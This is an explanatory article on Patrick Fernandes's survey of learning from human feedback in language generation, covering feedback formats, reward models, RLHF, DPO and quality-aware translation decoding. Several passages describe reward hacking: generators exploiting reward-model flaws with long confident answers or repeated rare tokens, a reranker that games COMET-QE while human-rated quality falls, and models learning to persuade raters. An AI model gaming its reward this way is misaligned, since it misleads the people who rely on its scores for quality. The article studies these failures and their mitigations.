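# Patrick Fernandes on integrating human feedback into language generation

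## Patrick Fernandes and the survey's definition of human feedback

Patrick Fernandes is a language technology researcher who works mainly on machine translation. In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues surveyed how people's judgements can improve the text that language models generate.

On an early homepage, Fernandes listed a first degree in computer engineering from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, a master's from Cambridge, a residency at Microsoft Research and an internship at Unbabel, a Portuguese translation company. According to the CMU Portugal profile *Patrick Fernandes*, Fernandes began a joint PhD at Técnico and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in 2020 under André Martins and Graham Neubig, who both co-wrote the survey. Fernandes also did research at Google.

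CMU Portugal, the partnership behind the joint degree, interviewed Fernandes after the September 2024 launch of EuroLLM, an open language model covering all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The EuroLLM team had reused training code from Fernandes, who led the training of an earlier model, CroissantLLM. In the interview, Fernandes said they thought the field was "finally getting over the idea that scale is all you need" and expected smaller models with better data. (Técnico announced a 22-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM in December 2025.) Fernandes argued that European models bring sovereignty and make room for languages other than English. But they thought the field's future lay more in applying models to new problems than in building better ones, and named drug discovery and mental health as areas they might move into.

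Fernandes expected to graduate in 2025. There seems to be no public notice of a thesis defence or a new job. Their latest known work is the EuroLLM-22B technical report of February 2026, listed on the bibliography page *Patrick Fernandes*.

### How models write and how programs grade them

A language model gives a probability to every possible output y for an input x. In translation, x might be a Portuguese sentence and y a candidate English version. The model builds the output one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

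p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, x)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the outputs in its training data as probable as possible. Much of that data comes from the web and includes errors and prejudices, so a model can do very well by this standard and still write false or toxic text.

Decoding turns the probabilities into a text. One method is to look for the most probable output, but no program can check every sequence, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^89 sequences of length 20. Beam search approximates the most probable output by keeping a handful of the most probable partial outputs at each step, extending them by a token and dropping the rest. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs can give different texts.

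Then someone has to judge whether the text is good. In translation, the cheap way is to compare it with a human reference translation. In an example from the survey, the source sentence is "A melhor comida do mundo é a portuguesa". A translator might write "The best food in the world is Portuguese", but the machine writes "The worst food in the world are Portuguese".

BLEU, the classic metric, counts the sequences of one to four words that the two versions share. Leaving punctuation aside, six of the machine translation's eight words match, as do three of its seven pairs, two of its six triples and one of its five four-word sequences. The geometric mean of those fractions gives a BLEU score of about 38 out of 100. "Nothing beats Portuguese cooking", a free translation with the right meaning, shares only one word and no pairs with the reference, so it scores zero. BLEU's designers meant it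 for whole test sets, where some of these accidents cancel out, but even there it doesn't account for paraphrase or meaning.

Learned metrics such as COMET are instead neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. Fernandes and colleagues report that such metrics correlate much better with human judgement than BLEU does. A COMET score is therefore an indirect form of human feedback, which is why a survey by translation researchers can treat translation metrics and chatbot training as parts of one subject.

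### Feedback as a function

The survey has eleven authors, from CMU, Técnico, the Portuguese research institute Instituto de Telecomunicações, Unbabel and the company Inspired Cognition. It came out in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in December 2023. It starts from a definition of human feedback as a family of functions, each of the form

h : X × Y₁ × … × Yₙ → F

X is the set of possible inputs, the Ys are sets of possible outputs, and F is the set of judgements a person can give. In the simplest case, a person reads one output and calls it good or bad, so n is 1 and F is {0, 1}. If the person compares two outputs, n is 2 and F is the set of possible orderings. The input can be empty, as when someone judges only whether a sentence reads fluently.

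The definition is broad, since F can contain numbers or whole paragraphs of criticism. But feedback must judge an existing output, so a reference translation that somebody writes from scratch counts as training data, not feedback. Fernandes and colleagues also exclude active learning, in which the model helps to select the examples that people label, and other set-ups where people and models interact during learning.

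They then sort the literature along four axes:

- **Format:** what kind of thing F contains.
- **Objective:** which quality of the output the judgement is about.
- **Use:** whether the feedback changes the model's parameters in training or guides the choice of output during decoding.
- **Modelling:** whether developers use people's judgements directly or train a feedback model to predict them, usually because asking a person about every output costs too much.

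The same four axes can describe two projects from 2022 that look unrelated. In Fernandes's translation research, the feedback consists of scores, the objective is translation quality, and a feedback model is used during decoding. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected rankings of responses to instructions, aimed to reduce toxicity as well as improve performance, and used a feedback model in training.

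### Six formats and one bad translation

The formats are easiest to compare on a single output.

| Format | Possible feedback on "The worst food in the world are Portuguese" |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.7 |
| Ranking | Worse than "Portuguese food is the best in the world" |
| Natural language | "This reverses the meaning: *melhor* is 'best'." |
| Multi-aspect score | Fluency 0.8, accuracy 0.1 |
| Post-edit | worst → best, are → is |
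| MQM | "worst": major accuracy error; "are": minor fluency error |

The score, the post-edit and the MQM marks come from the survey. Fernandes and colleagues illustrate the other formats with summaries and answers to instructions, and the entries above apply them to the translation.

The 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Gap* describes a general trade-off in which simple feedback formats are easier to collect and use in training but hold less information. The score is the clearest case. A reader who saw only the 0.7 would think the translation was decent, with a blemish or two, when it states the opposite of the original. People also find it hard to reduce a complicated text to one number, and different people do it differently. To make this easier, Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) asked for one to five stars and averaged the ratings, and others asked only whether a response was good or bad.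 But coarser scales are even worse at separating two outputs of similar quality.

Ranking outputs is easier than scoring them because people don't have to decide what a score such as 0.7 means. Ordering four outputs also provides six pairwise comparisons. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that this ease of collection may be why developers so often use rankings to improve models, since improving a model takes more data than evaluating it. But a ranking doesn't show how good the outputs are or how much they differ in quality. The top-ranked of four translations may still be terrible, and it may be only slightly better than the second.

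In a written comment, a person can name the error, explain it and supply the right answer. Li and colleagues (2017) collected such comments for a question-answering system, and some contained the correct answer or a hint at it. Comments are harder to train on than scores because a training algorithm cannot maximise a sentence as it can a number, so a model has to read the comment and act on it. The survey concludes that developers underuse this format, which is a little odd, given that people usually prefer giving detailed feedback to picking a label.

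Multi-aspect scores fall in between. In the table, they show that the problem is accuracy and that the English is mostly fine. But someone has to choose the aspects in advance and decide how much each one counts, and the scores do not show which word is wrong.

A post-edit does show where the error is, and the corrected sentence can be used directly as a training target. But it doesn't show how severe the error was. Replacing "worst" with "best" corrects the meaning and replacing "are" with "is" only corrects the grammar, yet both edits change one word.

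In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each stretch of text that contains an error and label the error's type, such as accuracy or fluency, and its severity. Evaluators add up the marks, giving severe errors more weight, to produce a score that anyone can trace back to the marked errors. The marks do not include corrections, and the method requires professionals' time. Fernandes and colleagues call MQM the standard for evaluating translation quality, but in 2023 they listed it among the feedback formats that nobody had fully exploited for improving a generator. Fernandes's AutoMQM, from the same year, gets a language model to produce such marks.

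### Helpful and harmless

The format of feedback does not specify what is being judged. To classify that, Fernandes and colleagues borrow a distinction from Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), who divided the task of aligning a language model into making it more helpful and making it less harmful. The survey defines helpfulness broadly enough to include any feedback on task performance, such as the accuracy of a summary, the quality of a translation or how well a response follows an instruction, because a system that performs its task badly cannot be helpful. Fernandes and colleagues call good performance necessary but not sufficient for helpfulness. For translation, they say only that quality should correlate with usefulness in whatever people do with the text.

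Harmlessness covers outputs that a developer wants the model to avoid. People giving feedback on it often check outputs against rules. Glaese and colleagues (2022) wrote a set of rules for a dialogue system and asked people whether its replies broke them. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and Bai and colleagues measured a trade-off between them. In a second paper that year, the Anthropic group found that AI feedback could make a model less harmful without making it less helpful, so the trade-off is apparently not fixed.

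The survey mostly leaves out honesty, the usual third member of this set, because, according to a footnote, none of the work it covers tackles honesty directly. That may be a fair description of the literature, but it leaves a gap. People can reward honesty only if they know whether an answer is true, and Fernandes and colleagues themselves warn, in their discussion of bias, that what is correct may differ from what people want to hear.

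The survey draws on the AI alignment literature mainly for a statement of the problem. It cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for the idea that developers want a model to match some goal that they can rarely write down in full. It credits Leike and colleagues (2018) with the proposal to learn the goal from feedback instead of specifying it. The survey's examples are more ordinary. One in the *Bridging the Gap* preprint is a summary that should contain all the core information even if it runs a bit long, and another is a commercial translation that must not get business-critical details wrong.

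### Who gives the judgements

In practice, h is a person with some level of skill who follows someone's instructions, often for pay. Developers can also collect feedback implicitly, for example from votes on Reddit, which gives them far more data and noise. Fernandes and colleagues note that no controlled study had tested how such choices affect the finished model, so much of the advice on collecting feedback is based on experience.

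Of the choices involved in collecting feedback, annotator expertise has the best evidence behind it, but the survey seems inconsistent about it. Its checklist for data collection says that crowdworkers can be sufficient for general-purpose translation. It also reports a comparison by Freitag and colleagues (2021) in which expert translators and crowdworkers ranked machine translation systems in a completely different order. The crowdworkers' judgements were less reliable than automatic metrics that compare meaning through learned representations of words. Untrained workers tend to judge by surface features, so they may rate a fluent mistranslation highly. For translation, this comparison should count for more than the checklist's general remark. It also makes it harder to call human judgement the gold standard, since a good automatic metric can be more reliable than crowdworkers. For easier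 tasks, such as recognising the emotion in a text, other researchers have claimed that a few crowdworkers can replace an expert.

Annotators within a group also disagree with each other. Researchers measure this with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce. If two people label outputs as good or bad and agree on 80 per cent of them, where chance would give 50 per cent, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa may be low because the instructions are vague or the annotators are unqualified, and a developer can fix both. It may also be low because the text allows several readings or the annotators hold different values. For instance, people from different backgrounds disagree about what counts as toxic, and better instructions will not remove that disagreement.

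Right after introducing h, Fernandes and colleagues call their definition a simplification, because people may give contradictory feedback on the same output and a single function may not capture that. The notation can represent this disagreement by giving each of K annotators a separate function, h₁ to h_K, but the disagreement is lost when a developer merges them. Suppose ten people rate a joke for harm, and five give it 0 and five give it 1. The average is 0.5, the same as if all ten had given it 0.5, and a model that learns from the average cannot tell the two groups apart.

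Most of the remedies in the survey treat disagreement as noise, such as estimating how reliable each annotator is or making annotators justify their rankings. These help when someone is careless or confused, but they do little for the split over the joke. The survey also cites critics who reject the idea of a unified human preference and regard some of the variation as useful information. Several studies in the survey found that tuning on human feedback moved models towards the views of US liberals on controversial topics. For general alignment, the survey recommends a large and diverse group of annotators, which reduces the risk of fitting one group's taste but doesn't settle how to combine their answers.

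The preprint of *Bridging the Gap* also points out that all K annotators can agree and still be wrong, so agreement doesn't prove quality. A person who sees one text on its own may fail to think of a better alternative and rate it too highly, so the survey recommends showing several diverse outputs and spelling out the criteria. In traditional reinforcement learning, people who train agents by feedback give much more praise than criticism, and the agent may then learn to avoid the goal it is supposed to reach. Text that sounds familiar also tends to get higher ratings, which is a particular problem for language models because a model that learns from such ratings may learn to persuade.

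The work can also harm the people who do it. Fernandes and colleagues cite a *TIME* article about annotators who earned two dollars an hour or less for labelling toxic content, and research that describes such pay as exploitation, especially in poorer regions. Steiger and colleagues (2021) reviewed the harms to content moderators and found that they ranged from slight discomfort to lasting psychological damage. Fernandes and colleagues reasonably add that moderators probably see more and worse material than most people who give feedback on model outputs. Still, Shmueli and colleagues (2021) argue that labelling toxic text, or prompting people to write it, can exceed the "minimal risk" that exempts a study from ethics review in the United States, and they urge academic researchers who hire crowdworkers to seek that review.

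## How feedback and learned reward models improve a generator

Once people have given their judgements, a developer still has to turn them into a better model. If the judgements are scores, Fernandes and colleagues write the goal as a search for the parameters θ with the highest average score:

θ* = argmax_θ E_{x∼D} [h(x, M_θ(x))]

M_θ(x) is the model's output for input x, and E is the average over the input distribution D. The survey divides methods for pursuing this goal into imitation, joint modelling and reinforcement learning.

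### Training on the judgements themselves

Imitation is the simplest method. The developer keeps the outputs that people approved, discards the rest and trains the model to make the kept ones probable by minimising −log p_θ(y | x) over the approved pairs. Li and colleagues (2017) did this with answers that people had marked as correct, and OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 partly on top-rated outputs. The weakness of this method is that discarding a bad output, such as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese", gives the model no signal that people rejected it.

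Joint modelling can use the rejected outputs too, because it trains on the output y and the feedback f together:

−log p_θ(y, f | x) = −log p_θ(f | y, x) − log p_θ(y | x)

The first term on the right trains the model to predict people's feedback on an output, and the second trains it to write the output. (Both versions of the survey print a plus sign before the second term, which would train the model to avoid the output.) The feedback can be a written comment, which a language model can learn to predict like any other text. Li and colleagues used the first term alone, so their system learned to predict people's comments.

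Training the second term on bad outputs would teach the model to write badly. Google trained its dialogue model LaMDA to write using only high-quality responses, and to predict ratings using all responses. LaMDA could then drop its own candidate replies that had low predicted safety scores. Fernandes and colleagues also describe a variant that minimises −log p_θ(y | f, x). This teaches the model what an output with good feedback looks like, so a developer can ask for one.

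Reinforcement learning works on the average score J directly. The classic algorithm, REINFORCE, follows this gradient:

∇_θ J(θ) = E_{x∼D, y∼p_θ} [h(x, y) ∇_θ log p_θ(y | x)]

For one input x, the average score is the sum of p_θ(y | x) · h(x, y) over all outputs y, where h is the score and θ the model's parameters. Only p_θ depends on θ, so the identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns the gradient into an average over the model's own samples. In practice, the model writes an output, someone scores it, and the update makes that output more probable in proportion to the score, or less probable if the score is negative. Almost any numerical feedback works because the update doesn't require differentiating the human judgement.

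Each new sample needs a new score, so developers often train models on logs instead. For example, Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) trained a translation model on implicit feedback from users' queries.

### Using comments without retraining

Sometimes a developer can't change the parameters, or the feedback arrives only after training. Fernandes and colleagues describe two ways to use it anyway.

One approach is a feedback memory. If a user points out that *melhor* means "best", the system stores the comment with the sentence that prompted it, as plain text or as a vector. When a new input arrives, the system retrieves comments on similar past inputs and adds them to the prompt. The model can then avoid repeating the mistake if the system retrieves the right comment.

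Iterative refinement instead uses feedback on the current draft. The user comments, the model revises, and they repeat this until the user is satisfied. A system can combine the two and save the comments for later users. But refinement takes the user's time on every text, and neither method makes the underlying model better at writing a first draft without help.

### Teaching a model to predict people's judgements

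A feedback model is a cheaper substitute for human raters. It takes an input and an output and returns a number, ĥ_φ(x, y), where φ is the model's parameters. If people gave scores, training can minimise the squared error between the prediction and the human score, (ĥ_φ(x, y) − h(x, y))². For example, predicting 0.4 for an output that a person scored at 0.7 gives a squared error of 0.09.

Rankings need a different loss, because nobody has supplied a target number. For a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the usual choice is

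L(φ) = −log σ(ĥ_φ(x, y⁺) − ĥ_φ(x, y⁻))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred output scores 2 and the rejected one 1, then σ(1) is about 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. With the scores the other way round, σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss is about 1.31. (The survey prints this equation without its minus sign. Minimising that version would teach the model to put the worse output first.) Only the difference counts, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.31, and a score means nothing on its own.

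To build a feedback model, developers usually start from the generator itself or a smaller model of the same family and train it on judgements of an earlier version's outputs. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Ouyang and colleagues found that larger feedback models, of up to 175 billion parameters, predicted preferences better but were unstable and expensive, so they settled on 6 billion. Votes from sites such as Reddit can provide a first round of training. The preprint by Fernandes and colleagues cites evidence that this helps models above a billion parameters, though less so as the amount of explicit feedback grows.

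### The KL term and overoptimization

Once the developer has a feedback model, they can replace h with ĥ and run reinforcement learning without waiting for human feedback. But the feedback model has errors, and training a generator to maximise its score will produce outputs that exploit them. Lambert's lecture slides on RLHF give examples such as long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that happen to trigger a quirk in the feedback model.

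The standard precaution is to charge the generator for moving away from where it started:

θ* = argmax_θ E [ĥ_φ(x, y) − β log (p_θ(y | x) / p_SL(y | x))]

Here p_SL is the original model after ordinary supervised training, and β scales the penalty. Suppose an output scores 3 and the new model makes it 20 times as probable as the original did. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.2 the penalty is about 0.6, which reduces the score to 2.4. The logarithm of this probability ratio, averaged over the new model's outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's distribution differs from the original's.

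Most projects optimise this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that also limits how far each update can move the model. Glaese and colleagues (2022) compared reinforcement learning, with a feedback model supplying the reward, to imitation of approved dialogues. People preferred the replies from reinforcement learning, and those replies broke fewer rules.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL term with an entropy bonus, which rewards more random output, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters then overoptimized severely. The entropy bonus doesn't limit drift as the KL term does, by penalizing a model more the further it moves from the reference model.

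Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of overoptimization, using GPT-3 models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large feedback model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller feedback models on its choices and optimised generators against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing.

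For best-of-n, which means sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the feedback model. The peak is at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for instance, quality improves until d = 2.5 and is back where it started at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, b·d becomes b·log d. The best-of-n formula passed a fair test: Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

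Fernandes and colleagues conclude from this work that training and reranking lead to similar overoptimization. This is true if one compares the gold score with the small model's score, but reinforcement learning drifted much further in KL divergence for the same gain, and it also reached a higher peak. Fernandes and colleagues also say that feedback models did no better than chance with fewer than 1,000 comparisons, but the threshold in the original paper is about 2,000.

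In the Gao experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. It only made the model stop sooner, which ending training early would also do. This fits poorly with the usual argument for the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on their settings, however, and the entropy study suggests that keeping the model close to the original can matter for stability.

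How far should a developer let the model drift, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of feedback. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the best possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Below log M, the developer gives up improvements that the data could support, and above it the extra drift risks overoptimization. They then trained feedback models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 choices by a 70-billion-parameter judge, and the peak gains fitted the predicted curve closely. (For the smallest model, a plain log M fitted about as well.)

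This growth is discouragingly slow. If gains were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. But the judge was again a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human preferences to future work.

### Does the method matter?

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without a separate feedback model. It starts from the fact that the penalised problem above has a known solution. The best generator multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

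r(x, y) = β log (p_θ(y | x) / p_SL(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z depends only on the input, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of the rejected output from that of the preferred one. Putting the difference into the pairwise loss leaves

L = −log σ(β log [p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_SL(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_SL(y⁻ | x)])

A developer can minimise this loss on stored comparisons, with no sampling during training. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred output and halving that of the rejected output lowers it to about 0.63.

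Fernandes and colleagues classified DPO as joint modelling. Partly because of its early success, they concluded that the feedback itself matters more than the method used to learn from it. They noted that large comparisons were still missing, but several now exist.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) gives the most direct evidence that preference data matters more than the choice of training algorithm. Better data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 per cent, while the largest gain from switching from DPO to PPO was 2.5 per cent, in maths. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used DPO throughout and changed only the data, and found that a smaller, curated mixture beat larger datasets.

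Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, varied the loss and kept the rest of the training set-up as constant as possible. None of the 20 DPO-type losses Li tested was significantly better than plain DPO. But the ranking of algorithms changed with model size. SimPO came last among the main preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Li trained on school maths problems with checkable answers, so the results are weak evidence about human taste.

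The strongest evidence against the survey's conclusion is from Meta. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model both offline, on answers it had written before training, and online, on new answers it wrote at each step. They also tried GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that beat the group's average. The same feedback model scored the answers throughout the chat runs, and a program checked them in the maths runs.

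| Training | Chat: win rate on AlpacaEval (%) | Maths: accuracy on Math500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 58.1 |

The scores in the chat column come from GPT-4 and are corrected for length. The correction matters because answers grew longer as training exploited the feedback model's bias toward long text. The choice between DPO and GRPO made little difference in maths and a moderate one in chat, where training online instead of offline made a much bigger difference. Updating the answer-writing model only every five or ten steps worked nearly as well as updating it every step.

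I think it is half right to defend the survey by saying that online training supplies different feedback, since the judgements concern what the model writes now. But DPO was simple largely because it could run offline, so this defence doesn't support the idea that simpler methods do about as well.

Overoptimization can also occur without a feedback model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the win rates of DPO-type methods also rise and then fall as the model drifts from its starting point, and that the Gao formula for reinforcement learning fits them well.

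### Learning from written criticism

The survey's claim that developers underuse written feedback has held up better. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a large language model critique the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model. They wanted the 8-billion-parameter model to give better first answers without a critic at test time.

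They tried two methods. In self-distillation, the model revises its answer after reading the critique, and training then makes good revisions more likely as first answers. In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the critique. This adds the first term of the survey's joint loss, −log p_θ(f | y, x), to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training on scores alone reached 37 per cent accuracy on a logic puzzle about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, compared with 80 per cent for self-distillation and 88 per cent for feedback modelling. The gains in competition maths were much smaller, for instance from 53 to 55 and 57 per cent on one test. Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct, so some of its gain came from the content of the critiques.

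Those critiques came from a machine. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used 14,000 real conversations in which users had replied to a chatbot. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The method computes the probability of each token in the chatbot's answer twice, with and without the complaint in view, and trains on the difference:

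A_i = log p_θ(y_i | x, o, y_{<i}) − log p_θ(y_i | x, y_{<i})

Here o is the user's reply and y_{<i} is the answer before token i. Tokens that look worse given the complaint become less probable. An 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly on all five benchmarks, with its AlpacaEval win rate rising from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent. A smaller model gained more on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding prompts.

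Written feedback could have helped developers more than it did in 2023. However, the large gains came from machine critics on puzzles with a right answer, and there is less evidence for feedback written by people.

### Feedback from AI

In AI feedback, a language model judges outputs in place of people. Fernandes and colleagues distinguish between a model that judges its own output and a separate model that criticises the generator's. Bai and colleagues' Constitutional AI (2022) takes the first approach, prompting a model to write harmful responses and then having it revise them according to written principles. In the second approach, a small critic trained for the task may be enough if there is plenty of feedback to train it on.

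AI feedback is cheap, and developers can collect it again whenever the generator changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that replacing human comparisons with a model's can be competitive with RLHF in some settings. But the survey notes that self-correction had shown promise in models already trained on human feedback, and suggests that a model may need such training before its own feedback is very useful.

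Song and colleagues provide a partial test, since a model that has learned to predict critiques can also criticise itself. They let models revise their answers for up to five rounds without help. In maths, reinforcement learning aimed at better self-criticism added almost nothing. Adding the critic's comments to the training produced clearly larger improvements, although these levelled off after a few rounds. This supports the idea that a model has to learn criticism from somewhere, but it doesn't show that the critic has to be human, because here it was another model (which had presumably learned from people at some point).

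### Objections to RLHF

The survey cites limitations listed by Casper and colleagues (2023). People judge inconsistently, someone may manipulate the feedback, and detailed feedback is slow to collect. A single reward function cannot easily represent diverse values. Generators exploit errors in the feedback model, and a trained model may perform poorly once deployed.

Of the objections to human feedback, inconsistency has the best answer, at least when it is random. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the judge's true preference, and the gains still followed roughly the same curve. But more data won't correct a bias that most annotators share, such as a liking for confident answers, and will only teach the model that bias more accurately.

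Detailed feedback has also become cheaper to collect, because models that critique text are cheap to run and users report problems without being paid. However, learning from users may make the model easier to manipulate, since anyone who can talk to it can then influence its training, though none of the experiments above tested this.

The usual proposal for handling diverse values is to stop using one reward function for everybody. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) ranks responses with a feedback model that accounts for a user's long-term history, and Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted models to simulated users with different tastes. Personalization works for tone or length, but it doesn't help much with a joke that half the annotators find harmful, where a developer has to decide what the model may say to anyone.

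Developers can reduce overoptimization, also called reward hacking, by limiting drift, collecting more comparisons or averaging several feedback models. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (2023) found that averaging reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work showing that the rise and fall in output quality is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n.

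Bai and colleagues retrained both the generator and the feedback model about once a week on new human judgements of deployed models, and crowdworkers rated the results substantially higher. Regular retraining also addresses a problem raised in the survey, that static feedback goes out of date as the generator's outputs change, but it requires people to keep providing judgements.

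## Choosing and training translations with quality metrics

In translation, developers rarely have to train a feedback model from scratch, because metrics such as COMET already predict human ratings. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues used such metrics to choose among a model's translations without changing the model.

### Why not take the most probable translation?

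Probability is not a good guide to translation quality. Very wide beams make the search more thorough but the translations worse, and Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found that the most probable output is often an empty string.

Part of the reason is that a sentence has many good translations, which share the probability, but there is only one empty string. Suppose a model splits 60 per cent of its probability evenly among 100 equally good translations and gives 1 per cent to the empty string. Each good translation gets 0.6 per cent, so the empty string is more probable than any of them.

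In quality-aware decoding, the model generates N candidates, and quality metrics then rank them. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues compared four ways to rank.

| Ranker | Picks the candidate y with the highest | Metric runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reranking | f(y) | N |
| Tuned reranking | w₁f₁(y) + … + w_K f_K(y) | K · N |
| MBR decoding | (1/N) Σⱼ u(yⱼ, y) | N² |
| Tuned reranking, then MBR | MBR score among the M best candidates | K · N + M² |

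Here each f is a quality estimation metric, which needs only the source and the candidate, and u is a metric that normally compares a translation with a human reference. The tuned reranker combined four quality estimation metrics with the model's own log-probability. An algorithm set the weights w to maximize a reference-based metric, such as COMET, on a validation set, so the system needs references only for tuning.

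MBR decoding uses the other candidates as stand-ins for the missing reference. Suppose a model offers three translations of the sentence about Portuguese food:

- A, the most probable: "The worst food in the world is Portuguese"
- B: "The best food in the world is Portuguese"
- C: "Portuguese food is the best in the world"

If the metric gives a similarity of 0.5 for A and B, 0.4 for A and C, and 0.9 for B and C, the average similarities are 0.45 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.65 for C. MBR decoding picks B, whereas a search for the most probable output would return A. This works because B and C are similar, so it would fail if most candidates made the same mistake.

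All those comparisons take a lot of computation. With 200 candidates, fixed reranking runs its metric 200 times and MBR decoding 40,000 times. Reranking with four metrics and passing the best 50 candidates to MBR decoding takes 3,300 runs, 800 for reranking and 2,500 for MBR decoding.

### What people thought of the results

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues tested over 150 systems on each of four datasets. For English–German and English–Russian news, they used large models that had won the 2019 round of WMT, the field's annual translation contest. For English–German and English–French talks, they trained small models on just over 200,000 sentence pairs each. The baseline was beam search with a beam size of five.

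The candidates mattered as much as the ranking. When the candidates came from plain sampling, the rankers mostly did much worse than the baseline. The large models therefore used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (here 0.6). The small models used beam search.

With the small models, tuned reranking improved both BLEU and COMET. With the large models, the two metrics moved in opposite directions. In English–German, the two-stage method raised COMET from 0.5795 to 0.6418 but lowered BLEU from 36.0 to 34.2. Either BLEU scored good paraphrases too low or COMET scored bad translations too high, and human evaluation was needed to determine which.

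In the first human study, professional translators rated 300 sentences per dataset on a scale of 1 to 5. With the small models, tuned reranking, MBR decoding and the two-stage method all beat the baseline significantly. In English–French, all three also scored slightly above the human reference. With the large models, the only significant gain was for the two-stage method in English–Russian, from 3.62 to 3.72.

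The second study used MQM and covered only the large models. Higher MQM scores are better here.

| System | German: COMET | German: MQM | Russian: COMET | Russian: MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.5795 | 95.66 | 0.5361 | 79.78 |
| Fixed reranking | 0.6012 | 93.47 | 0.6207 | 76.25 |
| Tuned reranking | 0.6276 | 96.20 | 0.6441 | 85.97 |
| MBR decoding | 0.6359 | 94.38 | 0.6242 | 83.65 |
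| Two-stage | 0.6418 | 95.44 | 0.6736 | 86.78 |
| Human reference | – | 97.04 | – | 99.30 |

In Russian, the two-stage method closed more than a third of the gap between beam search and the human reference. Major errors fell from 239 to 134, though critical errors hardly changed (49 to 45). In German, beam search was already within 1.4 points of the reference, so there was little room to improve. Only tuned reranking scored higher, and the difference was not significant. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues count the two-stage method among the best for both languages, but in German it scored slightly below beam search.

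The fixed reranker is a clear case of overoptimization. It chose translations by COMET-QE, the version of COMET that works without a reference. In German, its COMET score rose from 0.5795 to 0.6012 while its MQM score fell from 95.66 to 93.47, and the same happened in Russian.

The highest-scoring of 200 candidates will often be a translation that the metric overrates. COMET is similar to COMET-QE, so it tends to make the same errors and confirm the choice. The tuned reranker is probably safer because a candidate has to score well on four metrics and have a reasonably high probability.

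This makes COMET unreliable for evaluating any system that uses it to choose output. In German, COMET ranks beam search last of the five systems, whereas the MQM annotators ranked it second. Without the human studies, the fixed reranker would have looked like an improvement.

### Epsilon sampling

Plain sampling gives poor candidates because a model spreads a lot of probability over bad tokens. At one step of an English–German translation in *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023), all but five of the 32,000 tokens each had a probability below 2 per cent, but together they had 21.4 per cent of the probability.

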